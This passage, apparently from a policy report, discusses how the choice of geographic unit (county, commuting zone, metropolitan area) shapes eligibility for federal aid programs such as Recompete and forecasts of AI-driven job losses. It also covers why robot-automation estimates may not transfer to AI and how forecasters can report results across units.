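Some aid programs already use different rules for different geographic units. The federal Economic Development Administration's Recompete Pilot Program has $200 million for places where unusually few people aged 25 to 54 have jobs. According to the agency's *Recompete Pilot Program Fact Sheet* (2023), a metropolitan area, micropolitan area or commuting zone qualifies if its employment rate for this age group is at least 2.5 percentage points below the national rate. A county or city inside an area that doesn't qualify can still qualify on its own if its rate is at least 5 points below the national rate and its median household income is no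 more than $75,000.

Consider three commuting zones, each with two counties of equal size and no other borders that matter:

| Employment gaps of the two counties (points) | Gap of the zone (points) | Eligible counties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 2.5 | Both |
| 0 and 4 | 2.0 | Neither |
| −2 and 6 | 2.0 | Only the second, if its income is low enough |

A county with no employment gap qualifies in the first zone because of its neighbor, while a county with a 4-point gap in the second zone doesn't qualify. A lower threshold for larger areas makes some sense, because averaging makes extreme values less extreme, but the exact numbers are a political choice. In a brief for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Benzow traces the 5-point threshold to research by Timothy Bartik and describes all such thresholds as partly arbitrary.

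By Benzow's count, 1,420 counties qualify through a larger area and 141 qualify on their own figures, together about half of all US counties. Eligibility for most of these counties therefore depends on the borders of a zone or metropolitan area.

The program at least avoids forecasting errors by using actual employment, but it has to wait until people have lost their jobs. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) stresses speed, which is an argument for using forecasts. PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* summarizes a bill that would require workforce boards to consider published AI forecasts when they update their lists of in-demand occupations. A compromise would be to use zone forecasts to set money aside early, then use county data on actual losses to distribute it.

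### Unequal places and unequal workers

A forecast that some places will do worse than others doesn't show how unequal the effects on workers will be. If average pay falls by 2 percent in each of two zones, inequality between the zones doesn't change. But everyone's pay may have fallen by 2 percent in one zone, while in the other, 4 percent of workers lost half their pay and the rest lost nothing.

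The geographic unit also affects how unequal exposure appears across places. In the four-county example, exposure ranges from 0 to 6 across counties but from 1 to 5 across zones. Exposure would therefore look more unequal on a county map than on a zone map, although every worker has the same job on both.

Most of the people who lose their jobs may live outside the places with the highest rates of job loss. Suppose the share of residents with jobs falls by 0.5 percentage points in a zone with a million residents and by 2.5 points in a zone with 100,000. The large zone loses 5,000 jobs and the small one loses 2,500. If aid goes only to the zone with the higher rate of loss, two-thirds of the people who lost jobs get none.

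Acemoglu and Restrepo's results for different groups give a better idea of who lost from robots. The reduced-form effect on employment was −0.57 points for men and −0.34 for women. The largest losses were in blue-collar jobs such as assembly, welding and moving materials. Wages fell significantly only in roughly the bottom third of the wage distribution, but among workers without a college degree the losses extended to the 85th percentile. No education group gained, not even people with a master's degree or doctorate.

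Workers who are equally exposed to AI can have very different prospects. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) count 37.1 million highly exposed workers in the United States. About 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers are, on average, well placed to change jobs if they have to, while 6.1 million are in occupations whose workers are not. A map of average exposure combines the two groups, so the most exposed city isn't necessarily the one where people need the most help.

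Unemployment benefits avoid part of this problem because they go to workers rather than places. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill from October 2026 that would set national minimum standards for these benefits and cover more kinds of workers. At an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent, people could collect benefits for a year, twice the current standard maximum of 26 weeks.

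Geography can still matter under such a rule. If the 8.5 percent threshold applies to whole states, a hard-hit zone in a prosperous state won't get the longer benefits. The unemployment rate is also a poor trigger because, in the studies of both robots and earlier AI, most of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for work. Benefits also do little for young people whom employers never hired. Place-based aid may reach some of them, and Equitable Growth recommends including it even if job losses are geographically spread out.

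### Why robot estimates may not apply to AI

The robot coefficients are among the best-tested estimates of automation's local effects, but they can't be used directly to forecast the effects of AI, because one robot per thousand workers has no known equivalent in points on an AI exposure index. Converting both measures to standard deviations gives them the same unit, but it doesn't show that a typical difference in AI exposure is as harmful as a typical difference in robot exposure.

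The robot study also provides evidence that technologies can differ in their effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effects on employment or wages from investment in information technology or from capital investment in general, so the robot coefficient doesn't apply to all technologies, even those of the same period. In their view, each wave of automation can have a different effect, depending on how much it displaces workers and how much it raises productivity.

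AI also affects different places than robots do. The ten zones most exposed to robots are mostly in Michigan, whereas the zones Huang finds most exposed to AI include San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Boston. Some zones rank high on both measures. Pittsburgh, for example, is highly exposed to AI and was more exposed to robots than about three-quarters of zones. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) find in *The political geography of AI exposure* that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. They attribute this to where different occupations are concentrated.

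These places may adjust differently. An office worker who loses a job in a large city has more potential employers nearby than a welder who loses one in a small factory town. But a well-paid analyst who loses a job cuts local spending by more than a welder does, so the losses in shops and restaurants could be larger. A robot coefficient combines the direct loss with this knock-on loss in the proportions typical of factory areas, and there is no reason to expect the same proportions in San Francisco.

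The supply of AI probably also responds more easily to demand than the supply of robots does, because companies can deliver AI over the internet. About two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local robot integrators, which helps explain why robot services become more expensive as a zone uses more of them. Huang borrowed the supply parameter from the robot study and then tried other values. With a more responsive supply, output was slightly higher, but employment and wages were slightly lower.

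Even an estimate for AI can fail when AI adoption changes a lot. The highest adoption rate of any industry in Huang's data was only 6 percent. If another 100 firms per thousand adopted AI, the local coefficient would imply a fall of 75 points in the employment ratio, which would eliminate almost every job, so the coefficient can't be valid at that scale. Forecasts for generative AI should therefore start from evidence on generative AI, with the robot estimates as one scenario among several.

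### How to report a forecast

Digital Planet publishes its forecasts of job losses for every metropolitan and nonmetropolitan area, partly so that local officials can decide where to offer retraining and other support. Officials who use such forecasts need to know whether the results for their area would change if the forecasters used different geographic units. Forecasters can help by stating which unit they used for the coefficient, the exposure measure and the published results, and how they weighted the areas.

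If exposure data exist only for zones, the forecast should be for zones, even if employment data exist for counties. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* covers a similar case, in which a researcher has outcomes for districts but exposure only for the regions they belong to. If every region has the same number of districts and its exposure is the simple average of its districts' exposure, then an analysis that relies on random industry shocks gives the same result as a regression using regional data, so the district outcomes add no evidence about the effect of exposure.

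When county exposure data are available, the forecaster should repeat the estimate for counties, the 1990 and 2020 commuting zones, and some of the redrawn zones that Foote and colleagues published, keeping everything else the same. The forecaster could also compare metropolitan areas with their own counties. Officials can't easily interpret a range of coefficients, so the forecaster should report the results as jobs lost or percentage points for each place.

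For the four counties, such a report might look like this:

| County | Range of the three forecasts (points) | Forecasts with a loss of more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | −1.1 to −0.5 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | −2.5 to −1.9 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | −3.0 to −2.5 | 3 of 3 |

An official could commit money to county 4 now and look at recent layoffs before deciding about county 3. But the three forecasts don't deserve equal weight. If the within-zone slope is close to zero and there is evidence of heavy commuting, the forecast based on zone exposure is the most credible.

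This range shows only how sensitive the forecast is to the choice of unit. The forecaster should report sampling error separately, using standard errors that allow for shocks to whole industries. The forecaster also needs separate scenarios for the national effect, because no choice of unit can reveal it. For AI, these should include at least one in which cheaper goods and higher incomes outweigh the displacement of workers and one in which they don't. The ranking of places may be similar in both, but the number that lose jobs could be very different.

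Forecasters should also archive their predictions for each geographic unit before the outcomes are known. After a few years, they could compare the errors for the same counties to find out which unit gave the best forecasts.
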